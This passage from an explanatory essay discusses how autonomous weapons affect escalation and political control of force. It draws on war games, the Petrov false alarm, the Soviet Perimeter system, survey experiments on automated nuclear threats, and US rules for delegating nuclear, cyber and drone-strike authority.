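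The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that people had not expected and could not manage. The fighting grew until it killed people, and the first deaths sharply increased tensions. Before the game, the researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. The RAND report concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

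This is weak evidence, and RAND calls the report exploratory. The machines were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on what people in 2020 assumed such machines would do. It is impossible to tell from one game how much of the escalation came from speed and how much from the scenario or the players. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes problems common to most war games, including few runs, variables the organisers cannot control, and players' strong bias toward action. That bias is a problem in a study of escalation because real leaders can often choose to do nothing. The game is better treated as a demonstration that experienced people can lose control of such a crisis than as an estimate of how often they would.

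Later experiments have used stronger designs but addressed different questions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* ran crisis simulations in early 2023 as a randomised trial, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The trial varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, which bears only indirectly on speed. Others, such as *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compare human players with language models.

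### Command systems that serve two kinds of forces

A fast conventional campaign could also turn nuclear if it hits systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Laird, who also contributed to the war-game report, points out that many of Russia's command networks, air defences and early-warning radars serve both. He imagines a war in the Baltics around 2030 in which NATO, trying to expel a Russian invasion force, sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO would see this as a normal part of a conventional campaign, but leaders in Moscow might think that NATO has begun to disable their nuclear forces, and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still can.

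Ordinary missiles can cause the same misunderstanding. Altmann and Sauer trace the problem back to the precision weapons of the 1990s and expect autonomous swarms to make it worse. Small drones might have little chance of disarming a nuclear rival, but the possibility would make both sides more nervous.

Human control does little to prevent this. Suppose NATO launches a Harpy whose target library includes a type of radar that also gives warning of nuclear attack. An operator who watches the approach on a screen sees a lawful military target and has no reason to stop without knowing how Moscow would interpret the loss of that radar. Political leaders and their intelligence advisers are more likely to know this. They could remove the radar type from the library before launch or put all of Kaliningrad off limits, but Russian air defences there would then keep working and might shoot down NATO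 aircraft.

Conventional and nuclear forces do overlap, but Russia's reaction in the scenario is a guess. Horowitz doubts that rapid conventional defeat would necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, but he accepts that shared command systems complicate his argument.

### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983 Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, falsely showed five American nuclear missiles approaching. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide what to tell his superiors. Because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, he reported a malfunction.

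People often cite Petrov as a reason to keep a person in the loop. He is a good example of human control, but no political leader judged the alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors and then the Soviet leadership would have had a few minutes to decide, with a machine's warning and an officer's confirmation, though they might still have waited. Political control in such a system depends heavily on the people who assess the warning, because a leader with only a few minutes can hardly check their work.

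Altmann and Sauer mention other Cold War false alarms, including one in which someone fed training tapes into a warning system by mistake. Each time, people double-checked and held back. These cases are evidence that people can catch a machine's errors when they have minutes or hours, but nobody has comparable evidence about encounters that last seconds.

A modern Petrov might also be less sceptical because of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. Horowitz describes experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues in which people did a monitoring task, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

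This problem is worse in nuclear warning. Algorithms have no large record of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers have to train them on simulated data. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a system may work so well in peacetime that leaders come to rely on it, although it has never been used in the kind of emergency they bought it for.

### Buying time with automation

Automation can also leave more time to decide. If software cuts detection and assessment on the frigate to half a minute each, the minister has 6 − (0.5 + 0.5 + 3 + 1) = 1 minute to decide, instead of none. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to nuclear warning, arguing that software that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to deliberate and so makes them less likely to launch a hasty strike because of a false alarm.

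*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives examples of how AI might allow more time to decide. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect the odd readings that come from a broken sensor, which might have helped Petrov. These are mostly plans and possibilities, so the evidence that AI will allow more time is no better than the evidence that it will cause escalation.

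Agahi notes that software may recognise a missile but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a threat. More data can also slow assessment. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis while speeding up escalation.

Horowitz expects the danger to change as people gain experience. At first they may trust a new system too much. After some failures they may trust it too little and ignore an improved version that could have exposed a false alarm. Training can help with both mistakes, and political leaders need it as much as operators do if they are to use the minutes that software saves.

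The extra time may not last. If the rival buys drones that reach the frigate in four minutes, the minister is again one minute short. Even while the extra time lasts, the minister gets it only if the ship's standing orders require the captain to call; otherwise the captain may fire sooner.

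## Threats, signals and the political cost of using force

Governments often use force to send signals to a rival. A government that bombs one missile site warns that it could bomb the rest. If it then pauses, it may be offering to talk, and if it leaves an easy target alone, it shows that it could have done more. These signals work only if the rival believes that someone with authority chose them.

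By its own account, Iran sent both a threat and a sign of restraint when it shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, over or near the Strait of Hormuz on the morning of June 20, 2019. In statements collected by the United States Institute of Peace, General Hossein Salami, who led Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said the shootdown carried a "clear, decisive, firm and accurate message" about Iran's borders. Another commander said that an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people on board had also entered Iranian airspace, and that Iran had chosen to spare it.

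Washington had trouble interpreting Iran's missile attack. Riechmann (2019) reports that a senior US officer described it as an attempt to disrupt American surveillance of the Gulf. A few minutes later, President Trump said he had a feeling that "a general or somebody" had ordered it by mistake. Three days later, Vice President Mike Pence said the administration was not convinced that Iran's top leaders had authorised it. A person had presumably fired the missile, so the doubt was about political control rather than human control of the weapon.

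Such doubts can be dangerous. Lin-Greenberg (2022) recalls in *Wargame of Drones* that Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft during the 1962 missile crisis without Moscow's permission. President Kennedy said the United States should bomb the missile sites if the Soviets fired on more planes, so he might have gone to war over a decision that the Soviet leadership never made.

When a rival's weapons are autonomous, their software may also explain a change in their behaviour. Suppose a rival's drones have harassed a coastguard every night, and one night they stay away. The government thinks it equally likely that the rival wants talks or is preparing a larger attack. A rival that wants talks would order such a pause with probability 0.8, and one preparing an attack would do so with probability 0.2. If only political leaders can ground the drones, the government should raise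 its estimate that the rival wants talks from 50 to 80 percent after the quiet night.

Now suppose there is also an even chance that the software grounded the drones that night, perhaps because of the weather. A quiet night then has probability 0.9 if the rival wants talks and 0.6 if it is preparing an attack, so the chance that it wants talks rises only to 60 percent. The rival's leaders may have ordered a real pause and received little credit for it. They could explain the pause over a hotline, but that would help only if the government believed them.

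Confusion about who chose an act can also help keep the peace. Trump's theory that someone "loose and stupid" had fired gave him a reason not to treat the shootdown as Iranian policy. A government that wanted to avoid war could similarly blame an attack on a fault in its rival's software. But the rival could also attack on purpose and call it a malfunction, and after a few such excuses nobody would believe that a real malfunction was an accident.

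### Commitment by machine

Nuclear threats are hard to make credible because attacking a country that can retaliate is close to suicide. The rival knows that a leader would have to choose to attack, and doubts that any sane leader would. The economist Thomas Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance." He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. One can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip and drag the other down. In another of his examples, two drivers race towards each other, and one throws his steering wheel out of the window so that only the other can swerve.

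An automated weapon could serve the same purpose. Suppose a challenger gains *G* if it acts and the threat turns out to be empty, but loses *L* if the threat is carried out. If *p* is the chance of execution, acting has an expected value of

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

which is negative when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 90, the threshold is 10 percent. A machine that is 50 percent likely to launch would therefore deter the challenger, but a president whom the challenger thinks 2 percent likely to retaliate would not.

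The machine might also launch when the challenger has done nothing. Let *q* be the chance of such a false trigger during the crisis. If the president's country would lose 10 units by giving way and 1,000 in a nuclear war, switching on a machine that deters the challenger is worthwhile only when *q* is below 1 percent. At 2 percent, the expected loss from a false trigger is 20, twice the loss from giving way.

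False triggers also weaken the threat. A threat works partly because obeying it brings safety, but with false triggers a challenger that holds back may be hit anyway. Holding back is then worth −*qL* instead of 0, and the threshold rises to (*G* + *qL*)/(*G* + *L*). If *q* is 20 percent, the challenger holds back only when *p* exceeds 28 percent.

Elected leaders can still decide whether to build the machine, when to switch it on and what should trigger it. They could also keep an override. But a rival who knows about the override will wonder whether the president would let the machine launch the missiles, which is the doubt it was supposed to remove. In this use, automation strengthens the threat only to the extent that it weakens political control at the moment of decision.

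### Perimeter

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a similar system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, officials had to switch it on in a crisis before its seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors checked for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system tried to contact political and military leaders. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) adds that it reportedly passed launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty if no signal came within a set time.

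Perimeter therefore kept human control but not political control, since the officer in the bunker could still refuse to launch but the politicians made their last decision when they switched the system on. Daily Kos (2009), a political blog, quotes an account in which Soviet planners considered removing the officer as well but decided this was too risky.

The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, which made little sense if they meant it to frighten the Americans. A challenger responds to how likely it thinks a threat is to be carried out, and a secret machine doesn't change that belief. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who described the system in *Wired* in 2009, offers two explanations for the secrecy in an extract in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). He says the Soviets feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and that they had also built it "to deter themselves."

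Soviet leaders who saw an uncertain warning of attack might have felt they had to launch before they died. With Perimeter on, they could wait for better information, because retaliation would follow even if they were killed. *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* quotes Valery Yarynich, who helped build the system, as saying that it removes "unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." The system could therefore give political leaders more time to decide, but it could also take the decision away from them if they were dead or out of contact.

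Perimeter might trigger a launch when the country's leaders are alive but out of contact. RAND lists a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three scenarios for inadvertent nuclear war. A false launch would need faulty sensor readings, a broken link to the leadership and an officer willing to fire. That combination is unlikely in peacetime, but in a conventional war enemy strikes might already have cut the link, and the officer would probably expect a nuclear attack.

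Thompson told KPBS (2009) that the system still existed but that, as far as he understood, it was not on hair-trigger alert. Senior Russian officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018, according to War on the Rocks. It has since also been used to make a public threat. In the summer of 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Trump, who announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025).

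There was no doubt about who had chosen this signal, but Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, finds it unclear what the order involved. Lavikainen still considers the signal useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion. The Kremlin played the signal down and called for care with nuclear rhetoric, according to Shelton (2025) in *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*.

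### Experiments with automated nuclear threats

No government is known to have openly used an automated launch system to extract concessions, so *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) uses survey experiments. British respondents imagined that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin first warns NATO, in vague terms, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Each respondent then read one version of an explicit threat by Putin to launch a nuclear attack. In some versions the order goes to the Russian military, and in others an AI system will launch automatically if sensors detect a NATO strike.

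In a 2023 experiment with 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with an explicit threat without it. With automation, 20 percent strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 percent without it. Automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by 13 percentage points. A repeat of the experiment with about 1,060 people used less dramatic wording and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

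In October 2024 they put the milder version to 117 members of parliament, who read both kinds of explicit threat.

| Average answer of the MPs | Vague threat | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying it, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

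The MPs thought the two explicit threats were about equally likely to be carried out. If they reasoned as in Schelling's game, automation should not have affected their choice, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the computer. Or the MPs may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down to a machine.

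Most of the effect on the MPs came from making the threat explicit, which a leader can do without automation. The experiments also gave automation an advantage by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Such confirmation would be rare in a real crisis, when a government could announce a doomsday machine but leave it switched off, and its rivals would have to guess. The results give some reason to worry that leaders will be tempted by automated threats, but the case that such threats would work is fairly weak.

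### Whether uncrewed weapons make force cheap

Leaders may also use force more often if none of their own soldiers can die. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes an offensive war less deadly for the attacker, and therefore less politically risky for its leaders. A strong state could then invade a weak one with less opposition at home. They expect equally matched states to have more small clashes, any of which could escalate.

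Their argument cautiously assumes that the weapons obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. Better engineering doesn't solve the problem, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers. They also expect fewer witnesses on the battlefield, so voters and civilian leaders would learn less about what happened. Their main remedy is to forbid using autonomous weapons without a meaningful human presence in the same battle. This would deliberately keep some soldiers in danger so that leaders hesitate to use force, which is hard to defend to the soldiers' families.

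Requiring an operator to approve each shot wouldn't restore the political cost, since the operator could sit safely in another country. The argument therefore applies to remotely piloted drones as much as to autonomous ones. In both cases, political control remains formally intact. The president still decides whether to use force, but has less to fear from voters, and perhaps from laws that restrict the start of hostilities.

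Researchers disagree about how much voters care about casualties. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, cites research by John Mueller and others showing that casualties can reduce public support for leaders who backed a war. Other researchers, including Gelpi and Feaver, find that the public cares more about the war's aims and the prospect of success. If they are right, a pointless drone war would still be unpopular. The narrower claim that Americans are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft has better support. Studies that Lin-Greenberg reviews found this greater willingness among presidents, security officials and the public.

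### When the machine is the casualty

Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones make confrontations easier to start, but argues that they also make them easier to stop. He tested this in war games with 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American surveillance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

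All three teams in the crewed-aircraft games recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one concluded. Several of their players still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. In the crewed-aircraft games, an Army colonel said that "the gloves are off", and two teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

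Seven games is a small sample, but the result is hard to attribute to chance. If three teams would have recommended strikes regardless of the aircraft, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. A separate survey of 158 US military officers also found that they favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

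Most of the players were soldiers, though, and elected leaders may care more about public anger. Two real incidents suggest that governments can behave similarly. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. These incidents don't isolate the effect of having a crew, because the jet was also Russia's second loss in two months.

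In June 2019, an elected leader did decide how to respond when Iran shot down an American drone. Trump said that day, "We had nobody in the drone," and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference" (transcript in Iran Watch, *Remarks by President Trump and Prime Minister Trudeau of Canada*, 2019). Within about a day he had nonetheless prepared a strike on Iranian radars and missile batteries. By his later account, he asked how many people would die, was told 150, and stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due because he thought it out of proportion to the loss of a drone (quoted in Fortune, 2019). The United States responded with a cyberattack and more sanctions instead.

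The drone had no crew, which probably made it easier for Trump to cancel the strike, since 150 deaths looked excessive in response. That wasn't enough by itself, because the strike nearly went ahead anyway. Trump had also campaigned on ending long wars, and he had time to ask about casualties and call off the forces. He could have done neither if software had been set to retaliate at once. Pence and the national security adviser, John Bolton, then warned Iran not to mistake restraint for weakness, which shows how easily a rival can misread a cancelled strike.

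Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but each incident less likely to escalate. These effects could cancel out. Suppose a navy flies 10 crewed patrols a year near a rival's coast, each with a 2 percent chance of starting a wider conflict. If it switches to drones and the chance falls to 0.5 percent, 40 patrols a year would produce the same expected number of wider conflicts, 0.2 a year. Rivals may also shoot more readily at drones because they expect little retaliation, as Lin-Greenberg found in another war game. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for rival powers, so the net effect on stability is unknown.

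All this evidence concerns unarmed surveillance aircraft that an adversary shot down. If an autonomous drone sinks a patrol boat and kills the 20 sailors on board, the government deciding whether to retaliate is the one that lost the sailors, and the drone's lack of a crew gives that government no reason to hold back.

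## Reserving and delegating authority: nuclear weapons, cyber operations and drone strikes

American presidents have kept the decision to use nuclear weapons almost entirely for themselves. They have let officers or appointed officials approve cyber operations and drone strikes, but far more of them in some years than in others. How much they delegated has depended heavily on how many decisions there were and how quickly someone had to make them.

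### The always/never dilemma

A nuclear weapon should always work when the right person orders its use, and never otherwise. Arceneaux explains that these aims conflict, because most safeguards against a wrongful launch also make a proper one slower or less certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each independent check blocks 2 percent of valid orders and 90 percent of invalid ones. Requiring an order to pass three checks would block 99.9 percent of invalid orders, but also about 6 percent of valid ones, and the extra checks take time that a country under attack may not have.

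Coded locks, which Americans call permissive action links, ease this conflict by preventing a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher authorities. Soldiers can then keep a weapon close to the front without being able to use it on their own. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The two-person rule guards against a rogue individual by forbidding anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

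Civilians who order a lock on a weapon need to check how the military uses it, because the way a lock is set can make it useless. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the 1970s, later said that the Air Force had set the unlock code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Every nuclear state must eventually give soldiers usable weapons, because civilian officials don't operate them. Arceneaux classifies states by whether they do this in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one. Delegating early in a crisis is dangerous because a rival may see the preparations as a sign of attack, and because officers gain influence over policy just as information becomes least reliable. Late delegation is the safest for strategic stability, but a state that waits may lose its weapons to a first strike.

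### Eisenhower's instructions

President Eisenhower accepted some of the risks of delegation. In the mid-1950s he let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack without asking him first. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes war plans to use thousands of these air-defence weapons against Soviet bombers. He later extended the permission to retaliation. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the commanders of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic among those who received this authority.

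The permission applied only if there was a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces, and there was no time or no means to reach the president. It lapsed as soon as commanders could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the drafts, objecting that giving such power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out." He let only six or seven top commanders read the instructions, and wanted a senior Pentagon civilian to meet with those commanders and make sure they all understood the text the same way.

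But the instructions generally did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. If the Soviet army had overrun American troops in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, Burr writes, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority. No commander ever did, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because the attacks described in the instructions never came.

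Eisenhower's predelegation was a form of civilian control, since an elected president chose the conditions. But voters could not judge his choice, because the existence of the instructions became public only in the early 1980s. Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept them in force. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, unnamed sources said in 1998 that some elements of the instructions still existed.

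### The president's sole authority

Officially, only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons today, and nobody else, including the secretary of defense, has to agree. The two-person rule applies to the officers who turn the keys, but not to the president. Those officers check that the order is genuine and may refuse it if it is illegal. Arceneaux reports that Russia's procedure involves the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.

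In *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, argues that the highest elected official should decide on nuclear use because it requires trade-offs between national objectives and could lead to a much larger war (Lin, 2022). This supports a rule that no officer may launch without the president, but it doesn't show that the president should be able to launch alone. Sole authority leaves the country exposed to one person's bad judgement. Requiring a second civilian's consent would reduce that danger but take time, and Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a launch on warning of an attack may leave only minutes to decide.

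### The quarantine of Cuba

In October 1962 Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop Soviet ships from bringing more weapons to Cuba. He and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to direct it almost ship by ship. They let a Soviet tanker pass without a search. The first ship the Navy boarded was a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, which was less provocative than boarding a Soviet one. McNamara also went to the Navy's operations room and questioned its chief, Admiral George Anderson, about what his captains would do if a ship refused to stop. Accounts differ, but the two men evidently disagreed about whether such details were a civilian's business.

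McNamara had also approved a procedure in which American ships would drop small practice charges to signal submarines to surface. Washington sent Moscow a description of the signals, but the submarine crews apparently never received it. On October 27 American ships dropped charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo that Washington did not know about. According to one officer on board, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, but other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Historians still argue about how close he came to firing.

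On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. The unauthorised Soviet shootdown over Cuba also happened that day.

Kennedy and McNamara had fairly good control of the ships they were following, but some of the worst dangers arose elsewhere. The B-59 incident is especially troubling because a civilian had personally approved the procedure without knowing about the torpedo, so he could not properly weigh the risks.

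### Cyber operations

A government might carry out many cyber operations in a year, most with small effects. President Obama nevertheless centralised their approval in 2012 through Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Edward Snowden later leaked. An operation needed consensus among several departments, including Defense and State. It also needed the president's approval if it was likely to have serious consequences, such as deaths or retaliation against the United States.

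In August 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The text is still secret, but officials have said that it lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for urgent operations. The secretary can then make approval decisions that the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior advisers, would otherwise make. Lin, citing press reports, writes that under this system the Pentagon could override a State Department objection without giving a reason or telling the White House.

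President Biden was preparing to change that in 2022. The Pentagon would keep most of its authority, but would have to tell the White House and the State Department why it was going ahead with a disputed operation. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* adds that agencies could raise concerns through a "documented dispute resolution process."

There seem to be no published figures for how long approvals took under any of these rules. CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says* reports that Grant Schneider, a White House cybersecurity official in the Trump administration, said the 2018 process was much quicker and had brought "operational success." He was praising his own government's policy, and outsiders can't test the claim because most of the operations are secret. The Cipher Brief's *Memo to POTUS*, a mock briefing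 to the president, supports wider delegation but warns that, without firm conditions, the Pentagon could drag him "into more unwanted fights." No cyber operation is publicly known to have started such a fight since 2018, though secrecy limits what we can conclude from that.

Even Congress had trouble checking the policy. Representative Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum, according to the news site MeriTalk. After reading it, he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place. His opinion is more independent than Schneider's, but it is about the rules rather than their results.

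Lin would require explicit presidential approval for any operation that could reasonably be expected to affect an enemy's nuclear command system, and would delegate authority over most other operations to the Pentagon. Whether an operation needed the president's approval would then depend on its possible consequences, regardless of the weapon used.

A presidential memorandum of August 2026 allows private companies to take part in cyber operations against criminals. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), two program directors, one designated by the attorney general and the other by the secretary of homeland security, must approve every operation in writing. This requirement resembles a two-person rule for officials and gives appointed civilians control over contractors, but elected leaders need not see individual operations.

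### Drone strikes outside war zones

The best figures on approval times come from a leaked Pentagon study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. According to The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*, a military task force prepared a file on a suspect and sent it up through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs, the defense secretary and the National Security Council to the president. Obama approved each target but not each strike. The task force then had 60 days to attack, with the consent of the regional commander, the American ambassador and the CIA's station chief. The host government was also supposed to agree.

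*A Response to the "Drone Papers"* (Klein, 2015) reports that approval of a proposed drone strike took 79 days on average, or 58 without the longest case, and never less than 27. Reviewers rejected 4 of 24 proposals. The review added less than 4 percent to the time already spent on intelligence work, which averaged six years. A former special operations officer told The Intercept that if the 60-day limit for carrying out a strike ran out, analysts had to rebuild the case, which could create pressure to shoot before the deadline.

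Three presidents have since issued their own rules in White House documents: Obama in *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), Trump in *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), and Biden in *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (2022). The released texts of the last two are heavily censored.

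| | Obama, 2013 | Trump, 2017 | Biden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for a campaign | President approves | President approves in some cases, such as a new enemy group; otherwise senior officials from several departments | President approves a plan for each country |
| Named target | Head of the agency, if cabinet-level officials agree and the president has been told; the president, if they disagree or the target is American | Whoever the approved plan authorises | President approves each name |
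| Urgent strike outside the plan | President decides | The plan needs a change, through the usual review | President decides after a quick review |
| First written report | Within 48 hours | Within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign | Within 48 hours, after immediate notice |

All three sets of rules call for near certainty that a strike will not harm civilians, though each allows exceptions. The main change on paper was who judged whether a strike met that standard.

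On January 30, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's rules and restored his own from 2017, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). In February, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a directive giving commanders more freedom to choose targets. In Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), an official said that White House involvement under Biden had slowed strikes on targets that might soon disappear. In CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, another official acknowledged that the faster process raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. The second claim is perhaps more believable because it counts against the official's own government.

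### What happened after the rules changed

*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) offers stronger evidence about outcomes. It looks for a sudden change in civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan, using figures that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism compiled from news reports and official statements. Civilian deaths fell by about 12 a month, or two per strike, when the Obama administration began to require near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians in 2011, about two years before Obama announced the policy.

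Much of the reduction in civilian deaths from drone strikes came before the 2013 rules were signed. The journalist Bennett-Jones counts between 416 and 953 civilian deaths in 371 strikes before Obama's speech in May 2013, and between 0 and 6 in the 42 strikes after it, but this comparison can't show the rules' effect on its own because it doesn't separate out the earlier improvement.

The study has weaknesses too. Raman and colleagues chose the starting date partly from interviews with officials who had run the policy. Relations between the United States and Pakistan also deteriorated badly in 2011, and the number of strikes fell. Fewer strikes can't explain a fall in deaths per strike, but a change in the kind of target might. The result supports a strict standard that political leaders set and officials take seriously, but it doesn't show that the president has to approve each target.

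In Somalia, the number of strikes rose sharply after the 2025 change. *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*, by DeCamp (2026), puts the 2025 total at 124, about twice the previous record of 63, set in 2019, when the 2017 rules were also in force. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, also by DeCamp (2026), reports at least 104 more in 2026 by December 1. DeCamp writes for Antiwar.com, a site that opposes the campaign, but the figures come from the US military's Africa Command.

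Delegation probably doesn't account for the whole increase, because the president who loosened the rules also wanted a more aggressive campaign and might have approved many of the same strikes himself. There is also no reliable measure of how civilian deaths changed, because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. A Guardian investigation, cited in DeCamp's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026), found that American strikes killed 12 civilians, eight of them children, in the town of Jamaame in November 2025. One case isn't enough to establish a rate of civilian deaths, and without official estimates, civilian leaders, including those in Congress, have less information for judging the policy.

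Exceptions can also let commanders bypass central approval. Obama's and Biden's rules did not cover strikes in defence of American or partner forces. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* describes how, under Obama, the Pentagon classified many strikes in Somalia as defensive to avoid the review. Obama at first authorised attacks on only a few members of the Islamist group al-Shabaab who also belonged to al-Qaeda. Commanders in effect widened the war through regular "defensive" strikes on the group's ordinary fighters, and his administration then ratified this by declaring all of al-Shabaab a lawful enemy.

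### What carries over to autonomous weapons

A process that took 79 days for each target could handle 24 proposals in two years, but it could not keep up with drone swarms. If a panel of officials spent one hour on each target and worked ten hours a day, a force of 1,000 drones that each found one target a day would need 100 panels. Even then, the decisions would usually come too late, because many targets would have moved within the hour.

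Eisenhower had a similar problem with nuclear air defence, the first area in which he delegated the decision to use nuclear weapons. These weapons were numerous, and commanders would have had little time to use them. For conventional defences, the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* describes a December 2025 memorandum that gives commanders at American bases discretion to act against threatening drones. In both cases the delegated task was defensive. The case for delegation is weaker when a force can choose when to attack, because the force is then partly responsible for the short deadline.

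If politicians can't approve each use, they can still reserve the few most important decisions for themselves. Lin's rule for cyber operations would suit drones well. A commander could have general permission to attack air defences but would need the president's consent to attack any target connected with nuclear forces. The Somali experience suggests that the permission should also define self-defence narrowly. Otherwise a commander could send drones close to an enemy, wait for them to come under fire, and call whatever they did next self-defence.

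Coded locks like those on nuclear weapons could give partial control over autonomous drones. Engineers can build a drone that won't start unless two authorised people have approved its software with digital signatures. This lock controls whether the drone can be used, but not what it attacks afterwards. Requiring a fresh code from the capital before each attack also brings back the always/never dilemma, because an enemy can then disable the whole force by jamming the signal.

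Software updates have no close parallel in the nuclear case, because a bomb's function changes little after it leaves the factory. A drone that a minister approved in January may recognise different targets by March, after several updates, even though its name and appearance are the same. Permission could therefore apply to one version of the software and lapse when someone changes it. This would not create the pressure to shoot that the 60-day limit did, because an update need not come while the drone has a target in view. But commanders might delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault to avoid losing permission, so officials would have to review urgent repairs quickly.

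## Approving a weapon before it is fielded

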